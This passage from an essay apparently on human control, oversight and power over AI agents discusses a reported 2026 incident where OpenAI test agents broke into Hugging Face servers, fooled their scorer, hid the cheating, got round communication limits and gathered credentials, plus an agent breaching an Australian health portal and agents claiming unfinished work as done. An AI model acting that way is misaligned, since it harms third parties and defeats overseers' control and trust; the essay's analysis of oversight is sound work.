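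Handing work to an AI agent separates the four further. A user who tells an agent to clear her inbox and then goes to bed has chosen the goal but can't intervene until morning. A technician in the data centre could cut the power, though he has no right to and doesn't know what the agent is doing. Her employer has the right to decide what is sent from its email accounts, but may not know that she uses an agent.

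OpenAI chose the tasks and had the right to end the tests in which its agents caused the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It is less clear whether OpenAI was able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the means to take it. OpenAI had a working off switch throughout, but it didn't know about the attack while it was going on, so by this standard it couldn't intervene.

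### Setting goals and reaching them

Most definitions of control come from a particular field. Soldiers use the word for a commander's authority over other units, and engineers use it for changing a machine's inputs to get the output they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that aren't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition is meant to also fit a school teacher or a political party, since either can be in control without physically moving anything. Under it, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever we do, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw, because they couldn't win reliably.

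Being in control in this sense has four requirements:

1. One can set goals, and change them when they stop making sense.
2. One has a working *control loop*: one notices what is happening, decides what to do and acts, over and over.
3. One has *requisite variety*, meaning enough different responses to cope with whatever gets in the way.
4. The goals of those who do the work are close enough to one's own.

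A teacher who wants her class to understand fractions by Friday has to notice that the pupils in the back row are lost. She also needs a second way to explain fractions, and pupils who at least want to pass.

The list helps diagnose what went wrong in July. OpenAI could set goals, but its control loop failed at the first step because nobody was watching the message board. The fourth requirement also failed, because the agents were trying to fool the scorer OpenAI relied on. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. OpenAI lost control of a test but not of the company, and Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers.

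Some social theorists deny that anyone controls a political system or a public debate. Watson and Brezovec (2025) say that outsiders can only "perturb" such systems and should learn to work with their internal logic. Chin and colleagues reply that following this advice, by watching how a system works and then shaping its conditions, is much of what they call control. Their reply seems fair, since a good teacher works the same way.

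A different problem is that the definition looks only at whether people get what they aim for. A teenager whose rich father grants every request sets goals and reliably achieves them, but his father could stop paying tomorrow. People who depend on an AI agent for everything might be in the same position, and would count as being in control until the day the agent failed them. (Dependence of this kind is usually discussed under the heading of power.)

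### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard in 2018. They argued that people have *meaningful human control* over an autonomous system only if it meets two conditions, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, summarise:

- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. It tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.
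- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system or hold a finger over a button.

An OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a good test of what it means to be in charge of agents. It happened during a training exercise, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, so presumably nobody at OpenAI needed the portal's figures on medicine spending.

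Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons that are close to an action from more distant ones, such as a person's plans and values. A self-driving car can brake at the right moments and still ignore its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The Medicare agent similarly tracked the close reason, to find an answer, but not the more distant one, that OpenAI doesn't want its models to break into government websites.

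The agent responded to the portal's refusal by looking for a way to "scale the fence", as Australia's deputy prime minister put it, according to Information Age. It treated the refusal as an obstacle to get around rather than a reason to give up or ask someone.

It is also unclear whose reasons count. If only the developers' reasons do, a model whose developers don't mind burglary would pass the test whenever it committed burglary as they wished. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that the system should track the reasons people really have, whether or not they act on them. On that view, the agency's wish to keep its files private matters, and the agent fails the test. But Veluwenkamp also points out that some reasons apply to everyone. A system that tracks only those may behave well without being under any particular person's control.

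Whether the incident meets the tracing condition depends on how strictly we read the condition. Somebody at OpenAI presumably knew that its models were good at finding weaknesses in software. Whoever set a question about medicine spending is much less likely to have expected it to end in a break-in. If tracing requires one person who understood the system and could answer for this particular run, there may have been no such person. The company could fix this by putting a named manager in charge of every run, but that wouldn't stop an agent from getting past the barriers meant to contain it.

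### In, on and over the loop

Designers of automated systems describe a person's role by where she stands in relation to the "loop" in which a system acts and reacts. Someone *in the loop* has to approve an action before it happens. Someone *on the loop* watches the system act and can step in, while someone *over the loop* sets its goals and limits beforehand. An AI agent that buys flights could ask the traveller before each purchase, buy the ticket and give her an hour to cancel, or work within a budget and rules that she wrote last month. (The terms aren't settled, and some researchers treat the last arrangement as a variety of being on the loop.)

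These labels describe one person and one system, but oversight usually involves several people working at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a hospital whose AI system looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects the report on a particular patient within minutes. A developer notices over several weeks that the system is getting worse, and retrains it. A compliance officer uses patient reports to insist on retraining if the developer doesn't do it. If the hospital did the first task badly and the others well, it would protect later patients but not current ones.

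Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. Because they are formally responsible, they are likely to get the blame.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

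None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties for high-risk systems built into products start on 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies to apply the rules.

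Even then, many AI agents will fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the courts. An agent sold for sorting university applications would fall under Article 14, while one sold for booking travel would not. The list also doesn't include hacking tests or research into medicine spending.

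Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly. It assumes a system with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, whereas agents are meant to work largely without people. They open with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. A later version, with a second AI agent as its "CEO", did much better at Anthropic. But the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Anyone could have unplugged it, but the trouble came from many sales, few of which would have looked worth stopping.

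Baum and colleagues are more hopeful about Article 14. They argue that it allows oversight to take place mostly before an agent acts, and that the duty to make oversight effective may even require this. They may be right about the wording, but their reading doesn't help with agents that the article doesn't cover.

### Reading 70,000 messages

The agents in July exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on their board. If a person needs 30 seconds to read each one, then

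70,000 × 30 seconds = 2,100,000 seconds ≈ 583 hours ≈ 73 eight-hour days.

If the messages had arrived evenly over one week, a new one would have appeared about every nine seconds, and a single reader would have fallen further behind with each message. One agent that objected to the attack received a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In six minutes, the reader would have got through twelve messages while about forty arrived. So one person couldn't have followed the board in real time, let alone approved each message before it went out.

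This doesn't mean oversight was impossible. Seventy-three days of work for one person is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Eleven people, each reading for eight hours a day, could have finished within a week.

They also wouldn't have needed to read everything. OpenAI had meant its agents to work alone, so a single message was enough to show that something had gone wrong. Even someone who knew nothing about the plan could have read 700 random messages in under six hours. If one message in a hundred mentioned a target outside the test, the chance that the sample contained none of them would have been less than one in a thousand. But sampling is poor at finding rare events, and any particular message, such as that "GO", had only a one in a hundred chance of being picked.

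The figure of 30 seconds is a guess, and probably too low. A message like "GO" takes almost no time to read, but a file of code can take an hour, and many messages make sense only to someone who has followed the work behind them. Attention also fades after hours of watching.

One person therefore can't check every step as it happens. Whether slower checking is good enough depends on the harm an agent could do in the meantime. Taking a few days to catch an agent that gives too many discounts wouldn't ruin anyone, but the same delay could do serious harm if the agent were publishing patients' records.

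### Anticipatory oversight

If people can't keep up while agents act, they can do more of the work beforehand. Baum and colleagues call this *anticipatory oversight*. They imagine a professor who leads a research group and lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approved each reply, the agent would save her little work. If she only looked at weekly totals, she would miss much of what she cares about. So she writes a *normative agenda*, which sets out

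- what the agent is for, and which purposes come first;
- what it may and may not do;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case;
- when it must stop and ask her.

The agent works within this agenda, which she revises after inspecting what the agent did. Suppose it has declined a series of meetings, each for a good reason. Reviewing the week, she sees that most were with students, who tend to ask at short notice. She had never written down that students matter to her, because any human secretary would have known without being told, so she now adds it to the agenda.

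A farmer who checks the grass every week and moves the fence accordingly controls where the sheep graze, although he never touches one. If he moved away, the fence would still constrain the sheep, but he would no longer control them. Anticipatory oversight resembles the farmer's weekly control, provided that the professor really inspects and revises, and that the agent's behaviour changes when the agenda does. Baum and colleagues insist on both conditions. When they are met, she chooses the goal and can intervene, though only after a delay, except where the agent stops to ask. Without them, she only constrains the agent.

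The delay is the main weakness. By the time the professor notices, the students have already lost a week of supervision. She can put that right, but writing a better agenda can't undo the first break-in at a government website. The instruction to stop and ask is supposed to cover such cases, but it works only if someone foresaw the type of situation and the agent recognises it and stops. The agents at Hugging Face recognised that the attack was out of scope and mostly carried on.

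Baum and colleagues consider a related objection, that written agendas and inspection records may create an illusion of control. They reply that their requirements don't prevent the illusion but make it easier to spot. They also accept that current agents don't seem to meet the requirements, citing a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents sometimes reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. They conclude that companies should hold off on deploying high-risk agents that can't be overseen in this way. This conclusion is demanding, but it is hard to avoid if one agrees that such oversight is necessary.

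Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents and leaves aside agents that negotiate with each other. It therefore excludes the July attack and probably many of the cases where control is hardest to keep.

### What two online communities meant by "human control"

The professor can decide what control should involve, but groups of users may disagree about it. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compares two new Reddit communities. r/openclaw is about OpenClaw, software for running one's own AI agents, and r/moltbook is about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch.

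The data cover 1 January to 6 February 2026, though both communities became active only on 30 January. Shi and DiFranzo collected 865 posts and 1,868 comments and grouped them into 698 discussions, divided almost equally between the two communities. A statistical program then sorted the discussions into three topics based on which words tend to occur together, and one researcher matched each topic to a theme.

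| Theme | r/openclaw | r/moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and oversight | 54.6% | 20.1% |
| Delegating tasks | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| Reliability and things going wrong | 10.9% | 79.0% |

The two mixtures differ a great deal. The distance between them is 0.418 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and chance is very unlikely to explain it (p = 0.0005). Readers' net upvotes follow a slightly different pattern. Posts about human control received the most on r/openclaw, but came second to posts about security and privacy on r/moltbook.

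Shi and DiFranzo conclude that the Reddit communities r/openclaw and r/moltbook both use the term "human control" but mean different things by it. On r/openclaw it is about permissions, spending limits and ways to undo mistakes. On r/moltbook it is about who is really speaking, whether to trust them, and who answers for what an agent posts. These concerns call for different controls, since a spending limit doesn't show whether a person wrote a post, and a label that says "written by AI" doesn't stop an agent from deleting files.

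The data support only part of this. The communities do talk about different things, which isn't surprising, since one runs agents and the other watches them. But the claim about meaning rests on the researchers' reading of the discussions, and "human control" is partly their label for a cluster of words. The study also uses very few topics (three), and nearly four-fifths of r/moltbook falls under "reliability", which fits awkwardly with the claim that its members care mainly about trust and identity. The study covers about a week of activity, so these habits may have changed since.

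### Losing control

People who define control differently will also disagree about when someone has lost it. Chin and colleagues survey the published definitions of "loss of control" and criticize most of them for never explaining what control is. Somani and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Bengio and colleagues (2026) refer to AI systems that operate outside human control, and Ostridge (2026) to systems that actively undermine it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual loss, in which people become unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Following their own definition of control, Chin and colleagues say people lose it when they can no longer set goals and reliably achieve them.

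The definitions lead to different conclusions even in fairly simple cases. The table shows how they apply to the July attack and to courts that receive more AI-made fake evidence than they can check.

| Who defines it | Attack on Hugging Face | Courts full of fake evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | partly: oversight failed, but the damage was limited | no, if people told the AI to make it |
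| Bengio and colleagues | yes, until OpenAI stopped the tests | no |
| Ostridge | arguably, since the agents tried to fool the scorer | no |
| Kulveit and colleagues | no | only if the courts largely stop working |
| Chin and colleagues | yes, for both companies | yes |

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. This usefully corrects the usual picture of a machine seizing power. But it also means that a long power cut is a loss of control, and they accept that such losses are not new. Someone who worries about AI systems that resist correction needs a narrower term. It seems clearer to distinguish losing control *of an AI system* from losing control *of the things people care about*, and then to ask whether the first leads to the second.

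A few philosophers question whether we should want control over AI systems. Sven Nyholm points out that self-control is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI systems might also be wrong. If control comes in degrees, as it does on most of these accounts, we could have some control over advanced AI and lose it, even though others say we can't lose control because we never had it.

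The choice of definition already affects what companies test for. Meta's safety policy focuses on how people could lose the ability to understand and oversee a model, while xAI measures tendencies such as deception and flattery. A model could do well on one company's tests and badly on the other's. Lawmakers who want companies to report every "loss of control" would also have to choose a definition. In the Medicare case, nobody had to take control back from the agent and the damage was small, but OpenAI seems to have taken almost eight weeks to find out what its agent had done.

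## Power: whether a system holds it or only carries it

When a lorry's brakes fail on a hill, the driver loses control, but nobody says that the lorry has gained power over the village at the bottom. OpenAI lost control of its agents for part of July 2026. The agents may have had power over Hugging Face during that time, or they may have been more like the lorry. Restraining companies and governments should be enough if AI systems only carry their power, but it may not be if some systems hold power themselves.

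### What people mean by power

In *Automatic Authorities*, Seth Lazar (2024) distinguishes *power to* from *power over*. *Power to* is the ability to bring something about. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer has more of it if an AI system helps her write a good letter to her landlord. Alice has *power over* Bob if she can get him to do things he otherwise wouldn't, by changing how well his life goes, what his options are, or what he believes and wants. An employer that uses an AI system to cut a worker's shifts has power over him. Even a bulldozer has *power to* in a broad sense, so it doesn't require a will, but *power over* seems to require some kind of agent, and people disagree about what kind.

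The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished getting one's way from being obeyed. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) summarizes his term *Macht* as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, and *Herrschaft* as the probability that others will obey a command. A supermarket has Macht over a small farm if its AI agent can hold out until the farm accepts a price it objects to. A delivery company has Herrschaft if its drivers turn left when the routing software tells them to. A formal right to give orders is different from both, since everyone may ignore the orders. Macht requires a will by definition, while Herrschaft, at least in this short definition, requires only a command and people who follow it.

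In 1974 the political theorist Steven Lukes described three dimensions of power:

- *Winning decisions.* An online marketplace wants to charge its sellers for returned goods. The sellers object, but its AI system takes the money from their accounts anyway.
- *Setting agendas.* A council asks an AI agent to pick three possible sites for a school out of forty. The councillors argue fiercely about the three and never discuss the other thirty-seven.
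- *Shaping wants.* An employer gives its staff an AI assistant that keeps praising people who work late. After a year, nobody asks for shorter hours.

Someone who wins a decision must have wanted a particular result. The other two forms of power can occur without anyone intending them. For example, the agent may have dropped a good site only because the web page about it didn't load. Lukes accepted that people can exercise power without realising it, but he thought they must have been able to act differently.

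Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, studied *structural power*, the capacity to shape the framework within which others act. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies her idea to AI and finds structural power in control over finance, computing infrastructure, supply chains, technical standards and cloud platforms. A hospital in Chile, one of his example countries, might choose freely among ten AI systems that all run on the computers of a few foreign companies. Those companies have power over the hospital even if they have never heard of it. A holder of structural power must control something but needn't intend each effect.

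An AI system that wants nothing can't have Macht or win a decision in Lukes's sense, but the other definitions don't immediately exclude it. To hold power under those, it would still have to do more than carry out somebody else's decision.

### Automatic Authorities

Lazar calls automated systems *Automatic Authorities* when people use them to exercise power over others by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. For example, a search engine affects what someone learns about a vaccine, a benefits system affects whether she can pay her rent, and an image generator that won't draw celebrities removes an option.

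He measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. A lender has a greater *degree* of power over a driver if its software can disable her leased car as soon as she misses a payment, because that penalty is more certain than one that relies on a debt collector, who might never find her. *Scope* is the share of a person's life that someone can affect, and it grows as people rely on such systems for more things. *Concentration* depends on how many people are subject to one holder, such as the owner of a social network who can change what billions of users see.

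A very small influence can also matter if it affects enough people. Suppose ten million people vote in an evenly divided election, and an AI assistant makes each of them 0.2 percentage points more likely to vote for one party. That party gains about 20,000 votes from its rival and wins by about 40,000, though hardly any individual voter would have reason to complain.

Lazar argues that even people with good aims need further justification for using such systems, because some people's power over others raises objections whatever they use it for. It threatens individual freedom, puts people on unequal terms, and can stop a community from deciding its own affairs. Good results might outweigh these objections, but he thinks the objections are fully answered only when the right people exercise power in the right way and for a proper purpose.

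A British case shows how the three standards work. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), software at the Department for Work and Pensions flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud.

The power was meant to prevent fraud, which is a justified aim because it saves public money for people entitled to it. But the standard also covers the harm done in pursuing that aim, and the errors fell disproportionately on vulnerable households.

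Lazar judges how people exercise power by standards borrowed from the rule of law. Officials should treat like cases alike, give people reasons they can understand and let them challenge decisions. Officials who persistently misuse their power should face review and possibly dismissal. The department did badly by these standards because claimants had no meaningful way to contest a result that front-line staff relied on.

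*Who exercises the power?* How strict to make a fraud detector is a political choice, because a stricter setting misses fewer cheats but accuses more honest people. Suppose 20,000 of a million claims are fraudulent. A strict setting catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and flags 5% of the honest ones, while a milder setting catches 60% and flags 1%.

| Setting | Fraudulent claims caught | Honest claims flagged |
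|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16,000 | 49,000 |
| Mild | 12,000 | 9,800 |

The strict setting catches 4,000 more fraudulent claims but also puts 39,200 more honest ones under suspicion. The authority to decide whether that is worth it belongs to a minister who answers to parliament, not to an engineer at a software company, even if the engineer would choose more wisely.

The last standard is harder to apply to private companies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google and Apple provided the technology for apps that warned people of contact with an infected person. They chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't help the staff who traced contacts by hand. Lazar objects that the decision belonged to public health authorities, whether or not the companies made it well. The standard seems strongest where people have no practical alternative, and a health authority couldn't easily find another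 maker of phones. Newspaper editors are also unelected and influence what people know, but their readers can buy another newspaper.

So far, the people who deploy a system hold the power. Lazar thinks this can change when a system follows rules it has learned, at a speed and scale beyond anyone's effective control. Roughly, A very likely has power over B if

1. A can substantially affect B;
2. A is able to do otherwise;
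3. A isn't under the effective control of some other agent.

The welfare software fails the third condition, since the department could pause parts of it and did so after public criticism. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users, but they seem less clear than that. Nobody at OpenAI approves each answer, but the company can change all the answers by retraining the model. On the other hand, a magistrate has power over a defendant even though a ministry could remove her, so holding power can't require freedom from all control. Whether chatbots hold power therefore depends largely on what counts as "effective" control.

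### The case for a fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further than Lazar. They describe modern society as a balance between People, the State and Enterprises, and argue that some AI systems now belong beside these as a fourth societal actor. They call this actor the "Digital Gorilla", since everyone in the room has to adjust to it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People came to treat companies and states as actors because it was practical to do so, and not because they had discovered minds in them.
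2. In the same practical sense, something is an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and can't easily bypass or override it.
3. Some AI systems meet these conditions. Banks freeze accounts when fraud-detection software flags them, and applicants rewrite their CVs to get past screening software.
4. So some AI systems are actors, and they hold power of their own.

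They describe this as a "functional, not ontological" claim, meaning that it concerns the part AI systems play in society and not what those systems are. It implies nothing about consciousness, moral status or legal personhood. (They also think that comparing AI to older technologies has misled lawmakers, which is a separate argument.)

Each of the four actors can have five kinds of power.

| Kind of power | What its holder can do | Example for AI |
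|---|---|---|
| Economic | give or withhold money, labour and other resources | an agent that buys supplies by itself |
| Epistemic | control data and information systems | a model that produces artificial data for research |
| Narrative | shape opinion and behaviour through communication | a feed that decides which stories spread |
| Authoritative | command because others accept its legitimacy | a diagnostic system whose results doctors accept |
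| Physical | use force, or limit movement and access | a robot, or software that runs a power station |

At present AI's power is most obviously epistemic and narrative. Control of information also helps with the other three kinds of power. A company that knows more about a market can make more money in it, and an army with better data can aim better.

The criterion in the second step is too broad, because a traffic light meets it. Drivers organise their behaviour around the light, treat red as an instruction and can't easily override it, yet it isn't a centre of power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could answer that the systems they have in mind also combine information from vast numbers of people, have built-in value judgements, work in ways their operators don't fully understand, and become hard to remove once institutions depend on them. A traffic light lacks at least the first and third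 of these features.

A more serious problem is that whether people "can't easily override" a system depends on who they are. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled. The students couldn't override the algorithm, but the government abandoned it after a public outcry. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had learned to downgrade women's CVs. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use both cases to show how easily people lose trust in AI. The cases also suggest that the power belonged to whoever could withdraw the system.

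The comparison with a balance of powers has a similar weakness. AI is a strange fourth party to that balance because companies own most AI systems, choose their training data and can limit their abilities, as the paper acknowledges in its list of checks on AI. Parliament doesn't own the courts and can't quickly retrain the judges.

The paper also concedes that AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative", meaning that it comes from the people and institutions that rely on AI. This concession weakens the paper's case less, because something can have power without legitimacy, as a gang that controls a harbour does.

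The proposal is most persuasive where a system would be very hard to remove. If a bank has dismissed everyone who knew how to check for fraud by hand, its managers may have to put up with the software's mistakes for years. Even then, the power the bank lost may have gone to the supplier that maintains the software.

### Power with whoever configures the agent

Shariff, an independent researcher, argues that AI agents in large companies move power from one group of people to another. In these companies, he writes, the person who makes a decision often isn't the one named on the organisation chart, partly because people seek influence. He argues that an AI agent has no such ambition and pursues whatever objective someone gave it. He concludes that this makes the agent "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its design, though it might seem neutral.

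That control covers three things: the agent's objective, the actions it may take, and the records it consults to check its authority to act. Suppose a finance director has to approve every discount above 10%, and her company gives that task to an agent. An engineer raises the agent's limit to 15% to clear a backlog. The engineer has decided that hundreds of customers will pay less, though the director still has the title.

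Shariff wants companies to record who holds this kind of authority and to have an independent body, such as a board committee, audit it. He admits that this would restrict the kind of job he has a professional interest in holding. His framework also scores the gap between authority on paper and in practice, but nobody has tested his methods for measuring it. The engineer example doesn't depend on the score, and the advice to audit such changes seems sound without it.

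Others put companies first for political reasons. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, the German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues that we should describe AI as a network that includes data, users' unpaid contributions, machines and business interests, rather than describing AI systems as autonomous agents. We should then ask who gains power from this network and who loses it. Mühlhoff thinks the actors that need aligning with human values are the mostly corporate ones that build and deploy AI systems, rather than the systems AI researchers worry about, and that the way to align them is to regulate the industry.

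He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI systems as if they were people, but he recommends his own description mainly because it helps people criticise the powerful, rather than because it is truer. This makes the description hard to test, because someone committed to it might keep looking for the company behind a system even if the system had escaped its owners' control. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also defend their framework as a way of noticing things, so it has a similar problem.

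A different problem for Shariff's argument is that a perfect instrument does what its user wants, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the attack on Hugging Face. The claim that agents have no ambition also needs qualifying. OpenAI reports that some of its agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. They could have done this without valuing power for its own sake. Many people seek power only as a means to something else, and they can be just as hard to restrain.

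### Evidence that would favour each side

The disagreement is partly about which description is more useful and partly about facts that people could check. One test is to see what happens when the people in charge change but the system stays in place. When Twitter came under new leadership in 2022, the intentions behind the platform changed, and Lazar takes this as a warning about relying on a company's good will. If a new owner can quickly make a system serve new aims, the power probably belonged to the owner rather than the system.

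The view that power stays with people would also gain support if small changes to an agent's settings reliably changed what it did, and if the benefits went mostly to those who chose the settings. A system would have a better claim to power of its own if

- its operators knew what it was doing, tried to stop it and failed;
- it kept steering events towards results that no person had chosen, even after its operators had corrected it;
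- people or other agents followed its commands although nobody had given it authority over them.

None of these would be conclusive. People also fail to stop forest fires, so the first is much stronger evidence when the second is also present. And if a company could stop a system but doesn't because the system earns it too much money, that failure is evidence of the company's priorities.

### Who had power in July

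The definitions give different answers for the attack on Hugging Face, even though the facts are the same in each row.

| Sense of power | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Power to | the agents, which could break into servers and did |
| Macht | the agents, if they had a will; otherwise nobody, since OpenAI didn't want the attack |
| Herrschaft | some agents over others, but unreliably |
| Winning decisions | now and then a single agent, if agents can want things |
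| Setting agendas | OpenAI, which chose the tasks, and later the agents that proposed new ones |
| Shaping wants | OpenAI through training, and the agents through their messages to one another |
| Structural power | OpenAI, which owned the models and ran the tests |

The row on Herrschaft rests on messages that OpenAI published. When one agent asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step, others waited, reasoning that they should respect the request. But another agent complained that its peers had ignored its requests to pause. Agents could also block one another. When one proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a dataset and asked the group for "CONSENT or VETO", the reply was a refusal. OpenAI had the right to give the agents orders, but many of them found ways around its restrictions on communicating and using the internet, so for those weeks it had little Herrschaft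 in Weber's sense.

By Lazar's test, the agents very likely had power over Hugging Face. They affected the company substantially, and they could apparently have done otherwise, since some of them walked away. They also weren't under effective control, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

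It doesn't matter much here whether the 700 agents formed a single group. Lazar allows that power can belong to groups, which have some internal structure such as decision-making rules, or to aggregates, which don't. The agents were somewhere in between. According to Forlini, a lead agent often coordinated and assigned the work of hiding their cheating, but the attackers didn't all join at once, and many joined out of curiosity about the scorer.

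The attack is a weaker example of a fourth societal actor than it first appears, because no institution depended on the agents or accepted their decisions as legitimate. Hugging Face had to respond to them, but a company also has to respond to a burglary. A routine system that sorts benefit claims for ten years would fit the model much better.

There is also good evidence for the other side. OpenAI's choices created the conditions for the attack. It gave the agents tasks that may have been impossible, a great deal of computation, and fewer safeguards than its products have. In the company's later test, ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions made break-ins far rarer, which suggests that whoever chooses them has great influence over what agents do. Outsiders can't fully check how much the instructions mattered in July because, as Forlini notes, OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt it gave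 the agents.

On balance, the agents held power over Hugging Face for a few days in a thin sense, and OpenAI held the power that made theirs possible. These claims are compatible. A general who arms a militia and then forgets about it bears heavy responsibility, but the militia still has power over the people in the next village.

The agents' power was short-lived because OpenAI could end it by stopping the test runs and quarantining the weights of the model behind most of the attack. If OpenAI had tried and failed, the case that AI systems can hold power in their own right would be much stronger. OpenAI may have come closer to failing than the outcome suggests, since the agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July, the day it began stopping the runs.

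## One system deciding in many places

If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can usually try another. This works because employers make different mistakes. If they all use the same software, or near copies of it, the others may repeat the first one's mistake. Such a system can do a lot of damage while still under human control, even though each of its decisions looks reasonable by itself.

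### Five employers and one screening tool

Suppose five employers each screen applications with a tool that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and 10,000 qualified people apply to all five. If the errors are independent, a mistake by one tool makes a mistake by another no more likely. The chance that all five reject the same person is then

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 0.032%.

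If 10,000 people apply to the same five employers and each employer independently rejects 20% of them, about three people will be rejected by all five. If the employers all use the same tool, and it judges each applicant the same way every time, all five will reject the same 2,000 people.

| Wrong rejections per person | People, if errors are independent | People, if all use one tool |
|---|---|---|
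| 0 | 3,277 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 3 | 512 | 0 |
| 4 | 64 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2,000 |

The average number of wrong rejections per applicant is 5 × 0.2 = 1 in both cases, and an employer that checked its own error rate would find 20% in both. Far more people get no wrong rejections with the shared tool, so it isn't simply worse.

The condition that the tool judges each applicant alike matters because the harm comes from correlated errors. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and if a shared tool's mistakes were random each time, the results would match the independent case. Sharing a tool is the most obvious way to get correlated errors, but five tools from five companies could do nearly as much harm as one if they misjudged the same people.

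### Monoculture, homogenization and the leviathan

Farmers who all plant the same crop, a practice called monoculture, can lose everything to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use *algorithmic monoculture* to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They found that this reliance can make decisions worse overall, even without a disaster and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than any decision-maker's own method.

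In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. If both use the same ranking, the second firm takes whoever comes next on it, mistakes included. If the second firm uses its own ranking, it brings new information and may catch a mistake. Each firm still does better for itself by choosing the more accurate shared ranking, so both choose it, and together they can end up with weaker staff. The loss is modest and arises only under particular conditions, according to Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. (Raghavan is an author of both papers.)

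*Outcome homogenization* is a possible effect of monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the extent to which particular individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. The paper proposes that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, will produce more uniform outcomes. In its tests, sharing training data reliably homogenized outcomes, more strongly for individuals than for groups. Building on the same large model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

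In 2022 the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman introduced the term *algorithmic leviathan*, after Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful state. They argue that an arbitrary decision usually isn't a serious wrong in itself. If one employer throws away every application written in green ink, the applicant can go elsewhere. An arbitrary rule becomes a moral problem when the same rule shuts someone out of a large share of the available opportunities, even if the people it excludes don't share a race or sex.

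One firm after another rejected Kyle Behm, an American job-seeker whose story Cathy O'Neil told in a 2016 book. He eventually learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

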